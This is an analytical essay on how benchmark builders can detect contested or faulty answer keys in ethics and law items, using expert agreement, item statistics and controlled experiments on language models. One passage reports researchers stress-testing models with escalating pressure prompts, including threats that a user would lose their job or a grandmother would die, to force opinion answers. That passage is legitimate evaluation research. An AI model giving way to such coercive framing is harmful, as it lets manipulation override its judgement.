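Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false questions. Its estimates of the students' competence, made without the answer key, correlated at 0.93 with their real scores, adjusted for guessing. The method also recovered 39 of the 40 correct answers. It failed on a statement that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most students wrongly believed.

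If all respondents share one answer key, a single factor, competence, should explain most of the pattern of agreement among them. Every respondent should have a positive value on that factor, and it should explain several times as much as the next factor.

Romney and colleagues applied this test to what people in a Guatemalan town believed about 27 diseases. When 24 people sorted the diseases into contagious and non-contagious, the first factor accounted for 69% of the variance and the second for 8%, which is good evidence of shared beliefs. When 23 people judged which diseases needed "hot" or "cold" medicines, the first two factors accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative values on the first. The researchers then looked at the other 12 people alone, in case they shared a separate set of beliefs, but the first two factors were still almost equal. They concluded that the townspeople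 had no coherent set of shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines.

A benchmark builder could run the same analysis on experts' blind answers. If the answers to a set of ethics items divided consequentialists from deontologists, a second factor should appear. This test should come before estimating a key, because the formula assumes that a shared key exists. Suppose 20 experts, each with a competence of 0.8 on settled material, split 12 to 8 over a two-option item. Each expert's answer multiplies the odds by 9, so the four extra votes give odds of 9⁴, or 6,561 to 1, for the majority answer, even though 40% of the experts chose the other option.

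The test works better for a group of items than for a single one, and Romney and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on the inferred answer to any particular question. On the MMLU jurisprudence subset, 90 items with settled keys could produce a dominant first factor and hide the disagreement over 15 others, so a researcher would need to analyse the suspect items separately. The test also assumes that experts answer independently, which is doubtful if they learned the subject from the same textbook, since they may repeat its opinions as well as its facts.

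### Disagreement and right answers

A question can have a right answer even when experts disagree about it. Ronald Dworkin argued that even hard legal cases almost always have one. In his view, the right answer follows from the principles that best fit and justify the community's past legal decisions. Working this out is difficult, so able lawyers can get it wrong. In *Smith*, both the majority and the dissenters argued as though the statute had a correct reading.

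Moral realists can say much the same about ethics. Many philosophers believe both that there are moral truths and that many of their colleagues are mistaken about them. In the PhilPapers survey, 1,067 philosophers favoured moral realism, but only 644 favoured virtue ethics, the most popular theory. So at least 423 of the realists, about 40%, did not favour virtue ethics, and the minimum is higher for either of the other theories.

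Experts have also disagreed on questions where one side was wrong. In 1990 the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote about a game show with a prize behind one of three doors. After the contestant picks a door, the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize and offers a switch. Vos Savant correctly said that switching doubles the chance of winning. Thousands of readers, including many with doctorates, wrote to disagree. A blind check that year might have marked the question as contested, even though its answer key was correct.

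A benchmark builder can reply that a knowledge test needs an answer key that shared expertise can establish, whether or not there is some further truth. Suppose consequentialism is true. A test that keys it as true would give a mark to a consequentialist who had barely studied ethics and deny one to a deontologist who knew every argument. The key would be correct, but the item wouldn't show which of them knew more about ethics, and the test's author would have no accepted way to show the deontologist her mistake.

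This reply fails if "establish" just means "win a vote", since most of the students were wrong about *Spartacus*. In the PhilPapers survey, 79.5% of philosophers accepted non-sceptical realism about the external world, but the sceptics and idealists among the rest had not overlooked a fact that everyone else knew. A better requirement is that experts can resolve the disagreement by methods their field accepts, such as checking a text, running an experiment or giving a proof. The game-show item meets this requirement because anyone can list the possible cases or simulate the game. "Is consequentialism true?" doesn't currently meet it, even for those who are sure of the answer.

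Dworkin could object that legal argument, including reasoning about moral principles, is such a method. On that view, the justices in *Smith* used the method that establishes the answer, yet they divided six to three on the same materials. Dworkin could consistently say that either the three or the six were mistaken. A test author can cite the judgment to support an answer about what the Court held, but siding with the six on the merits only adds another opinion.

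## What patterns in model responses can detect

Collecting blind answers from experts for thousands of questions is expensive, but every benchmark run produces answers from language models, and statistics on those answers can flag suspect items before anyone reads them. The simplest is the item-total correlation, which measures how strongly success on one item goes with a high score on the whole test. On a good item, models with higher overall scores are more likely to be right, so the correlation is positive. If it is negative, the better models are doing worse on the item than the weaker ones, and the answer key may well be wrong.

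Stronger models tend to do worse than weaker ones on questions with wrong labels. *β³-IRT* (2019), which applied a related statistical model to machine-learning classifiers, found that the items on which stronger classifiers did worse were mostly mislabelled. No such items appeared in data without labelling errors. When the answer key is contested, whether this pattern appears depends on which models reject the keyed answer.

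### Why a sound item should agree with the total

*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical argument for treating a negative correlation as a warning. The argument starts from the common practice of summarizing a model's ability by its total or average score. Strictly, this assumes that the total contains everything the answers reveal about ability, so two models that each get 70 items right provide the same evidence of ability, whichever 70 they were.

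This assumption is stronger than it looks. Suppose two models each get exactly one of two items right, but not the same one. Their totals are equal, so it can't matter which item each got right. That is possible only if the odds of success on the two items (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) stand in the same ratio for every model. If a weak model's odds are three times as high on one item as on the other, a strong model's must be too. As long as a model's answers to different items are independent once its ability is fixed, one number for each model and one for each item then determine the chance of success:

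P(model *i* gets item *j* right) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*z*ⱼ − θᵢ))

This is the Rasch model, where θᵢ is the AI model's ability and *z*ⱼ is the item's difficulty. An AI model has a 50% chance of success when its ability equals the item's difficulty, 73% when its ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

Under the Rasch model, greater ability raises the chance of answering each item correctly. Models that get one item right therefore tend to get others right, so the covariance between any two items can't be negative. An item's covariance with the total score is its own variance plus its covariances with all the other items, so it is positive unless every model gets the same result on that item. A clearly negative correlation between an item and the total score means that either the item is faulty or the total doesn't summarize ability.

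### What reviewers found among the flagged items

Truong and colleagues tested this on nine benchmarks, each with results from 40 to 91 models. They ranked the items by their average correlation with the other items, using a form of correlation designed for right-or-wrong answers. Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. In the best case, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw.

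Many of the flaws did not involve interpretation. In GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the grading program rejected "$7.00" because the reference answer was 7. When the researchers checked the first 100 GSM8K problems, about 30 were invalid, all but two because of grading faults. Even a random selection from GSM8K would therefore be about 30% invalid. The 84% figure also doesn't measure how many invalid items the method missed. An earlier review had marked 88 of 997 GSM8K problems as invalid, and none of the statistics that Truong and colleagues tried found all 88.

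None of the nine benchmarks tests philosophy or law. The closest to ethics is ThaiExam, which draws on Thai school and professional examinations. One of its flawed items describes a doctor who must rush to a badly injured patient just as the national anthem starts, during which Thai custom requires people to stand still. The keyed answer is to run back by a route where nobody can see. The Thai reviewer thought that running straight there was morally better and that the key reflected the examiners' emphasis on outward conformity. Another item asks how to respond to a hungry boy selling garlands, and the keyed answer is to consider how much money you have before deciding. The reviewer found most of the kinder options just as defensible.

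An MMLU item on American foreign policy makes sense only alongside its textbook chapter, like some of the jurisprudence questions. It asks what "American multiplication table" meant, and the keyed answer is population growth. The phrase isn't a standard term, and the reviewer traced it to a congressman's remark in 1846.

These examples show that contested keys can produce suspicious correlations, but not how often they do, because the reviewers read only the flagged items. Truong and colleagues warn that purely numerical signals may miss cultural ambiguity.

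### Better statistics and the data they need

A scalability coefficient measures how well an item fits with the rest of a test. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, propose a new one, the signed isotonic *R*². For each pair of items, it measures how much of the variation in one can be predicted from the other, using a rule in which a better result on one item never leads to a prediction of a worse result on the other. They then add a plus or minus sign to show the direction of the association and average the results over all pairs.

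Each statistic's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen bad item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Statistic | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Tests taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the rest of the test | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| Signed isotonic *R*² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |

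The new coefficient does much better on high school mathematics and on the human tests, but slightly worse on the MMLU subjects, which range from chemistry to foreign policy. The MMLU result is weak evidence about contested keys, because reviewers had looked for bad items mainly among those that a similar correlation had flagged. A contested item that the correlation missed would count as good.

Hardy and colleagues count an item as bad if it has several defensible answers. But a suspicious value isn't enough to tell whether an item is ambiguous, wrongly keyed or off the subject, so somebody still has to read the item.

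Nobody can calculate any of these statistics from published totals. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish the result for every item by default, and offers an archive called OpenEval with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. One objection is that publishing items makes it easier for them to leak into training data. The paper's response is that developers can't filter out test questions they don't know about, and that evaluators could delay release or restrict access. Another objection is the extra work, but the models have already produced the answers, so evaluators mostly need to convert, check and upload them.

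The paper illustrates the value of such data with responses from 66 models to 567 MMLU items. Performance on one item had a correlation of 0.84 with the score on the rest of the test. Two other items had correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them.

Releases of test results are more useful if they include the option each model chose. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Correlated Errors in LLMs (HELM MMLU)* does this for 71 models. One moral scenarios item asks whether it was wrong to hide diabetic children's presents until Christmas morning, and whether it was wrong to eat "a slice of my friends tasty pork shoulder". About 65% of the models chose the keyed answer, that neither was wrong. Qwen2.5 72B, the ninth-best model overall, answered that only eating the pork was wrong. That would be a fair answer if the narrator hadn't asked first, but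 readers would miss this possibility if the release only marked the answer "incorrect".

Averages for whole subjects are less useful for detecting contested answers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how well each MMLU subject's items separate strong models from weak ones. The three lowest averages were for college mathematics, abstract algebra and high school mathematics, where experts rarely disagree about the answer but the items were hard for the models.

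### One contested item, two groups of models

Suppose a test has 101 items. On 100 of them, four strong models each get 90 right and four weak models each get 60 right. The remaining item asks for the most compelling criticism of Llewellyn's two styles of judging. The keyed answer is C, but A is also defensible.

In one group of eight, only one strong model matches the key, along with three weak ones. For an item with right-or-wrong results and two groups like these, the correlation is

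*r* = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*))

where *a* strong models match the key and *b* don't, while *c* weak models match it and *d* don't. This gives (1 × 1 − 3 × 3)/√(4 × 4 × 4 × 4), or −0.5, and a reviewer would flag the item.

Suppose the question, the key and the case for A stay the same, but in another group of eight models, all four strong ones and one of the four weak ones match the key. The correlation is then (4 × 3 − 0 × 1)/√(4 × 4 × 5 × 3), or about 0.77, which most test designers would regard as excellent.

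| Strong models matching the key | Weak models matching the key | Correlation with the rest of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | −0.50 |
| 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.26 |
| 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.77 |
| 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | Undefined |
| 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Undefined |

The correlation exposes a contested item only when the stronger models match the key less often than the weaker ones. An even split among the strong models isn't enough. If they rule out the two bad options and choose between A and C at random, half of them match the key. Weak models that guess among all four options match it only a quarter of the time. The correlation is then about 0.26, so the item looks like an ordinary hard question.

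Eight models are also too few for a reliable result. If four of them, chosen at random, match the key, the correlation is −0.5 or lower about 24% of the time. With 64 models divided in the same proportions, a correlation that low would almost never occur by chance. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, and found that their method became more precise as the models became more varied.

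### Models that share a reading

Adding models helps only if they don't all interpret questions the same way, and there is strong evidence that their answers are related. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined 71 models' answers to MMLU in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

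The pattern holds for more recent models and for law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On average, 87% of the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option. The strongest models resembled one another more than they resembled weaker models from their own companies.

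Different models may make similar errors partly because their training text overlaps. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests this explanation for the errors that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google made on 568 forecasting questions, where the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Similar designs and similar training on human feedback could also contribute. If the leading models were all trained on the textbook behind a contested answer, they may all choose that answer, and the question will look excellent.

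The models may also all miss the keyed answer. In the Colombian test, every model missed a criminal law question about when the law begins to protect life, and Manrique and colleagues gave "contested doctrine" as the likely cause. This item has no item-total correlation, because the models' results on it don't vary. Neither do the four other items that every model missed or the 95 that every model got right, so the statistic is unavailable for about a third of the test. In Stanford AIMS Lab's data, none of the 71 models chose the keyed answer to an MMLU question about a state that requires extra signatures from first-time candidates.

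A reviewer can find these failures by listing the items on which the models agree on an answer other than the keyed one. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) found seven MMLU-Pro items on which at least 36 of 37 models chose the same option and the key marked it wrong. Six of these items had either a wrong key or more than one correct answer. The study of twelve models that found 63 wrong MMLU keys used the same idea. Like the audit by Vendrow and colleagues, this check misses contested keys when every model chooses the keyed answer.

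*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) argues that studies can exaggerate how alike models are, because two unrelated models will often agree if both succeed on easy items and fail on hard ones. When the researchers accounted for item difficulty, most of the excess agreement on MMLU disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, they found almost no excess agreement, but they found more as they added models from other developers. With only similar models in the analysis, they had attributed the models' shared behaviour to the difficulty of the questions. A question with a contested key would likewise look hard if all the models' answers differed from the key for the same reason. They couldn't determine which explanation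 was right for the MMLU data.

A long list of models can be less varied than it looks. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) analysed 1,000 open models, but they came from only 50 combinations of model family and size. Difficulty estimates from two random halves of the list correlated at 0.992. The estimates are therefore stable for models of these kinds, but they would be just as stable if the models shared the same interpretation of a contested question.

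### Schools of thought as a second dimension

A negative correlation can also appear when every key is correct. Suppose a test has 90 items on legal positivism and 10 on natural law, each asking what a named thinker held. Four models that know positivism best get 80 positivism items and 3 natural law items right, for a total of 83. Four others that know natural law best get 60 and 9 right, for a total of 69. If only the second group answers a particular natural law item correctly, that item's correlation with the rest of the test is −1. The total mostly measures knowledge of positivism, so it doesn't sum up what the models know about law.

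Truong and colleagues allow for this by giving each model several abilities instead of one. In a simple version, success depends on a model's knowledge and on its leaning towards positivism. If knowledge and leaning are unrelated, the covariance between items *j* and *k* has approximately the same sign as

*a*ⱼ*a*ₖ*V* + *b*ⱼ*b*ₖ*W*

where *a* is how strongly success on an item depends on knowledge and *b* is how strongly it depends on the leaning. *V* and *W* are the variances of knowledge and leaning across the models. Suppose item *j* rewards a positivist reading (*a* = 1, *b* = 1) and item *k* rewards a natural law reading (*a* = 1, *b* = −1). The expression becomes *V* − *W*, which is negative if the models differ more in leaning than in knowledge. This is most likely near the top of a leaderboard, where the models know about the same amount.

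Hardy and colleagues suspect that a single dimension dominates in language models, because they all learn mainly by predicting internet text. If that is right, few sound items will have negative correlations. But this shared training would also make the models more likely to interpret contested questions alike, so fewer of those items would have negative correlations too.

Evidence on the number of dimensions is mixed. Jo and colleagues found that one was enough to describe the mostly commercial models in their MMLU data. Open models tested on MMLU-Pro formed two clusters, which matched the models' origins better than their strengths in different subjects. The OpenEval paper identified four dimensions in MMLU-Pro, including multi-step calculation, recall of facts and judgement about cases. Hardy and colleagues advise analysing each topic separately when a test has several dimensions, but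 this doesn't help when the schools of thought disagree within a single topic.

Removing flagged items can make a test more one-sided. Suppose a 108-item jurisprudence test has 95 sound items, 12 contested items with positivist keys and one with a natural law key. All the models know the material perfectly, but half favour positivism and half favour natural law. The positivist models score 107 and the others 96. All 13 contested keys are equally open to dispute, but the 12 positivist ones have correlations of 1 and the natural law one has a correlation of −1. If the test's makers delete only that item, the gap between the two groups grows from 10.2 to 11.2 percentage points.

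## What controlled experiments with models show

Statistics on finished test runs can show that a question produces unusual results, but not why. To find out why, researchers have to change something about the question and compare the models' answers. MMLU's moral scenarios are a useful first case because early models did very badly on them, and the subject matter would have been a natural explanation.

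### Two scenarios in one item

MMLU's moral scenarios subset has 895 items, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *MMLU Moral Scenarios*, or about 6% of the test. It draws on ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020). ETHICS has separate parts on justice, duty, virtue, well-being and commonsense morality, and the MMLU items resemble the short scenarios in the commonsense part. Paid online workers wrote those scenarios in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator doesn't. Other workers relabelled each scenario, and the researchers threw out scenarios with low agreement. They also avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

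Each item in MMLU's Moral Scenarios task presents two scenarios and asks in which of them the main character does something clearly wrong "according to ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". The options are both, only the first, only the second, or neither. *Let's Do a Thought Experiment* (2023) prints the full wording of the question.

This wording ties the item to a place and a date, so the question is about what people think. The place doesn't quite match the data, because ETHICS used English speakers from Canada and Great Britain as well as the United States. The country makes some difference, since annotators in India agreed with 93.9% of the labels in the commonsense test.

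### Asking about one scenario at a time

In the MMLU paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported especially low accuracy on moral scenarios, a verbal task, even though such careful filtering should have made the items easy. GPT-3 was close to guessing on questions about morality. The ETHICS results from the same year suggest that moral judgement wasn't the whole problem. Given commonsense scenarios one at a time, GPT-3 got 73.3% right, against 50% for guessing. If its mistakes were independent, it should have judged both scenarios in a four-option item correctly about 54% of the time (0.733²), roughly twice the 25% expected from guessing. The comparison is rough because the ETHICS test also contains long scenarios from Reddit.

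Corey Morris tested the idea in *MMLU's Moral Scenarios Benchmark Doesn't Measure What You Think it Measures* (2023). Morris split each item into two yes-or-no questions with the same anchor, and accuracy was 37% higher. The models' ranking also changed. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 did no better than the much smaller Vicuna-13B on the paired items, but it narrowly beat GPT-3.5 Turbo on the single-scenario questions. Among models with 13 billion parameters, those that did better on the pairs did slightly worse on the single scenarios.

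Some of the gain could arise because a yes-or-no question is easier to guess and requires only one correct judgement. Morris therefore kept both scenarios together for two models and replaced the lettered options with short statements about each scenario. GPT-3.5 Turbo then matched its single-scenario accuracy, and Vicuna-13B closed 63% of the gap between its accuracy on the original questions and on single scenarios. If Morris scored the two statements separately, easier guessing and the need for only one correct judgement would explain part of that improvement too. But much of the difficulty apparently lay in converting two judgements into one letter.

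The gap reportedly vanished with GPT-4, but in a later comment Morris found that it was still large in Gemini 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, it mostly closed when the model was allowed to reason before answering and was moderate otherwise. These models are now old, but a low score on an ethics test is still weak evidence that its answer keys are contested.

Some of the keys are also open to dispute. According to Morris, four out of five people had to agree on a scenario for it to be included. If 70% of Americans thought an act was wrong, five chosen at random would agree that strongly about 56% of the time, so the filter could let through scenarios on which a large minority disagrees.

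Other parts of ETHICS may have more serious problems. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored 67.4% on 400 ETHICS scenarios but 98.8% on another two-way test of moral judgement. On the virtue part, where models judge whether a character trait fits a scenario, every model scored below the 88.3% that a program would get by always giving the more common answer. In one printed example, a woman receives too much change and returns it at once. The traits offered include "honest" and "wise", and evidently only "honest" is labelled as fitting. "Wise" might also fit on Aristotle's view that full virtue requires practical wisdom.

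### Writing flaws in twelve benchmarks

Options such as "Wrong, Not wrong" break a rule educators follow when writing tests, against combining several answers in one option. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) illustrate the rule in *BenchMarker* with the moral scenarios options. Their rubric has 19 such rules, taken from research on nursing examinations. They had language models check up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks, one rule at a time, with a definition and six examples for each rule. They also looked for items that appear online and for shortcuts, which are cues in the options that give the answer away.

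Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best judge of writing errors in benchmark items, agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa 0.53), so the error counts are estimates. An estimated 64% of the MMLU items broke at least two writing rules, enough that educators would consider them unacceptable. Ten models averaged 77% accuracy on those items and 83% on the rest of MMLU. Across all twelve benchmarks, the figures were 75% and 83%.

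Removing the items found online, or those with shortcuts, did not change the order of the ten models, but removing the items with two or more writing errors changed the order of the top six. The next table gives their accuracy, with each model's rank in brackets. The last column is the average over 100 random samples of the same size as the cleaned set.

| Model | All items | Items with fewer than two writing errors | Random samples |
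|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.8% (1) | 95.8% (2) | 91.6% (1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.4% (2) | 93.7% (4) | 90.8% (3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.5% (3) | 96.1% (1) | 90.9% (2) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.8% (4) | 95.3% (3) | 89.9% (4) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.2% (5) | 91.9% (6) | 87.2% (5) |
| GPT-5 Nano | 82.5% (6) | 92.7% (5) | 86.8% (6) |

Gemini and Sonnet also swapped places under random sampling, but a statistical test showed that removing flawed items caused a larger change than sampling would explain.

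The researchers compared one set of questions with another, rather than repairing the badly written ones and testing the models again. This makes the evidence weaker, because badly written questions may also be harder for other reasons. For example, crowd workers may write clumsily about the same everyday situations that models find difficult.

None of the 19 rules covers matters of opinion. Balepur and colleagues chose the rubric partly because it leaves out subjective rules found in other rubrics, such as avoiding trivial material. The closest rule is "Single Best Answer", which forbids equally correct alternatives. Their example asks where to get something made of wool that can't be worn, and offers both a fabric store and a clothing factory. A judge could apply this rule to the question about Llewellyn's two styles, but it would have to decide whether two criticisms were equally compelling.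 If its judgment matched the question writer's, it would pass the item. The drop in accuracy from writing flaws therefore doesn't show how much contested answer keys affect accuracy.

### The extra options in MMLU-Pro

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) made MMLU harder partly by having GPT-4 Turbo write six more options for each question. Some of the new "wrong" options were correct. Gemini 1.5 Pro searched for these, and human experts then reviewed what it found and removed more than 2,200 options. In the finished test, 83% of the questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47.

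Balepur and colleagues estimate that 10% of MMLU items and 22% of MMLU-Pro items break the rule that a question should have a single best answer. Implausible distractors are also more common in MMLU-Pro, at 17% compared with 7% in MMLU. One MMLU-Pro item asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits particles. The keyed answer is "zero", but one of the added distractors, "does not change", means the same thing.

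The formula for contested keys gives a check on that 22%. If each of those items had two equally good answers and a perfectly informed model picked the keyed one half the time, its expected score would be 78% plus 11%, or 89%. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 92.38%. So either the judge flagged too many items, or the model chose the keyed option on them more than half the time. The test might have been in its training data, or the original answer might be better worded than the machine-written copy.

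Adding options could do more damage in philosophy and law than in physics. For example, MMLU's question about the fair play argument leaves out Nozick's objection. A language model asked for six additional plausible objections might well supply it, and the test would count that option as wrong. A physics reviewer can calculate that an added option is correct, but a reviewer of this question would have to decide that Nozick's argument is better than the keyed answer.

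*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) adds more distractors to MMLU-Pro's ten options because more plausible options make the task harder. But a model's score also falls when one of the added options is correct.

The order of the options affects scores as well. *ABCD* (2026) reports that many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order, and that even small changes in position lowered accuracy substantially. The paper attributes this to models relying on position. Disagreement about the subject doesn't explain the effect, since moving an option from C to F doesn't change whether it is defensible.

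### Rewording the question

A model's score partly measures luck if its answers depend on the exact wording of the questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, including MMLU. They did not change the answer options, and they gave all six versions of each question to 34 models. On average, a model gave at least two different answers to between 15% and 30% of the questions, depending on the benchmark.

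The models may be more stable than this result suggests, because each question had six chances to produce a different answer. If all questions were alike and the wordings independent, a model that departed from its usual answer only about 3–6% of the time would produce the same result.

The models' ranking hardly changed when Lunardi and colleagues paraphrased the questions. Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between rankings that is 1 when they are identical, was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Scores usually fell, and 28 of the 34 models did better on MMLU with the original wording than with typical paraphrases. The researchers suspect that models had memorised some of the original questions, though automatic paraphrasing may also have made a few questions less clear.

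Many of the models were small or old. The best was Mistral Large from November 2024, and six scored at about the level of guessing. In the main experiment, the models had to answer with a single number and no written reasoning. Among the larger models, the more accurate ones were also more consistent (a correlation of 0.79), so current models should do better. *Despite "super-human" performance, current LLMs are unsuited for decisions about ethics* (2022) reported that rewording short ETHICS scenarios could mislead GPT-3, but this is also evidence only about early models.

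Contested items might be more sensitive to paraphrasing than others, because a small change in wording can switch a model's answer when it rates two options about equally. Paraphrasing a contested item may also be more likely to change its meaning. Changing "What does Hume's passage establish?" to "What does Hume's passage show?" could matter to a Hume scholar, whereas a similar change to a question about the pancreas wouldn't. Lunardi and colleagues didn't test whether contested items are more sensitive, because they didn't separate them from settled ones.

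### Forcing a choice on questions of value

Items that ask directly for a moral or political view have no agreed answer, so researchers have studied them mostly in questionnaires without an answer key. One popular questionnaire, the Political Compass Test, contains 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents must agree or disagree with each one, either strongly or not, and cannot choose a neutral option. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) tested how much this format affects the result in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*.

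Researchers first gave the propositions and options to ten models without requiring them to choose. Four models never picked an option, and even the most compliant did so only 75.8% of the time. Of 100 sampled answers that the test couldn't score, the model stressed in 95 that it couldn't express an opinion, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only six. The researchers then tried stronger instructions, up to a warning that the user would lose their job and a grandmother would die. One Mistral model then always chose an option, while both versions of GPT-4 almost never did.

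The next experiment compared multiple choice with writing. GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model wrote blog posts, opinion pieces and similar texts about each proposition, after being told to take a clear stance. On 19 of the 62 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model mostly agreed when choosing an option but mostly disagreed when writing. Neither model showed the reverse pattern on any proposition. If a benchmark had an answer key for these propositions, the same model would have received opposite marks on about a third of them, depending only on the format.

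Open answers weren't fully stable either. Across ten versions of the writing instructions, GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on 13 propositions and Mistral on 10. Across ten wordings of the multiple-choice question, GPT-3.5 did so on 23 and Mistral on 14. Röttger and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in the settings where people will use them and limiting any claims to those settings.

*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the forced format, arguing that fixed options make it practical to compare millions of responses, though it concedes that they can't capture everything a model might say. It also cites an earlier finding that models lean in the same political direction on many different questionnaires. This fits Röttger and colleagues' own results, in which both models stayed in the libertarian left quarter of the chart under every multiple-choice wording.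 A model's overall leaning can therefore be fairly stable even when its answers to particular propositions are not. Because a benchmark marks each item separately, it depends on those less stable answers.

### The missing experiment

Controlled experiments have varied the format, options and wording of questions, but no published experiment appears to have varied only whether the answer key is contested. The closest work is *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), which introduced MoralChoice, a set of scenarios that each offer two actions. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports that MoralChoice has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, where one action is clearly worse, and 680 high-ambiguity scenarios, where both actions break some moral rule. Because the two sets use different scenarios, any difference in a model's behavior between them could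 be due to the ambiguity or the subject matter.

The ETHICS benchmark has the same limitation. It includes about 1,000 contentious scenarios on which Reddit users were split. In 2020, three models were poor at telling these from clear scenarios, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

Other studies change one factor at a time, but they test different factors. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) alters the circumstances of MoralChoice dilemmas, and *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* adds text that shouldn't affect the answer. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compares instant answers with answers given after reasoning on 100 scenarios, including ten that appear in two equivalent wordings.

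A direct test would ask the same question with and without an anchor, and keep the options the same:

| Version | Stem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unanchored | Is an extremely unjust statute still valid law? | The key says yes, but experts disagree |
| Anchored to the key | According to H. L. A. Hart, is an extremely unjust statute still valid law? | Yes |
| Anchored to a rival | According to Gustav Radbruch in 1946, is an extremely unjust statute still valid law? | No |

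The third version is needed because an anchor can act as a hint. A model that answers yes to everything would get the second version right and the third wrong. Experts would also answer every version without seeing the answer key, to confirm that they disagree about the first and agree about the others.

An anchor adds words, and the extra words alone might affect the answer. The experiment would therefore need a control group of settled questions with harmless anchors, such as "According to standard textbooks, what did Austin hold law to be?" MMLU's moral scenarios could provide more controls. For example, removing the reference to American standards from the racetrack item should change very little.

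Let *A* be a model's accuracy on anchored items and *U* its accuracy on the unanchored versions. The effect of a contested key is then

(*A* − *U*) for contested items − (*A* − *U*) for settled items

Suppose a model gets 94% of the contested items right with an anchor and 60% without one, while its scores on the settled items are 95% and 94%. Removing the anchor lowers accuracy by 34 percentage points on contested items and 1 point on settled items, so the effect is the difference, 33 points. On a test like MMLU's jurisprudence subset, where 15 of 108 keys seem contestable, a 33-point loss on those items would lower the model's overall score by about 4.6 points. Running the experiment on models from several developers would show whether the loss differs between them.

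Fifteen items would be too few. If removing the anchor changed the answers to 36% of the contested items from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, the 34-point difference would have a standard error of about 13 points with 15 items and under 4 points with 200.

The models would also have to respond to the anchor. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) tested small changes in wording that greatly changed the meaning of moral scenarios. One scenario described a person who pays off debts before buying "things for themselves". When researchers changed those words to "food for their children", people's average rating fell from 2.56 to −0.32, while GPT-4o mini's rose slightly, from 3.7 to 3.81. A model this insensitive to a few words might give Hart's answer even when the question names Radbruch. Newer models are probably more sensitive to such changes, and the version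 anchored to a rival would reveal which ones aren't.

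## How examination boards and benchmark builders guard against contested answers

Teachers and examination boards had to deal with questions of opinion long before anyone tested a language model. *A Review of Multiple-Choice Item-Writing Guidelines for Classroom Assessment* (Haladyna, Downing and Rodriguez, 2002) sets out 31 guidelines for writing test questions. An online summary, *Haladyna (2002)*, gives the sixth as "Avoid opinion-based items."

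The advice dates back to at least 1989. ADEA's *Item-Writing Guidelines/Rules/Suggestions/Advice as Derived from 46 Authoritative Textbooks* (2006), a handout for dental educators, reprints a list from that year by Haladyna and Downing that includes it. For true-false questions, the handout adds that a writer who uses an opinion should give its source, which is a form of anchoring.

### Textbooks and experiments

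The rule against opinions rests mainly on textbooks. Haladyna and colleagues drew on 27 textbooks and 27 research studies and reviews for their 2002 list of rules. Frey, Petersen and colleagues (2005), in *Item-writing Rules*, point out that only four specific rules on that list had uncontradicted experimental support, and that two of those four had only one supporting study each.

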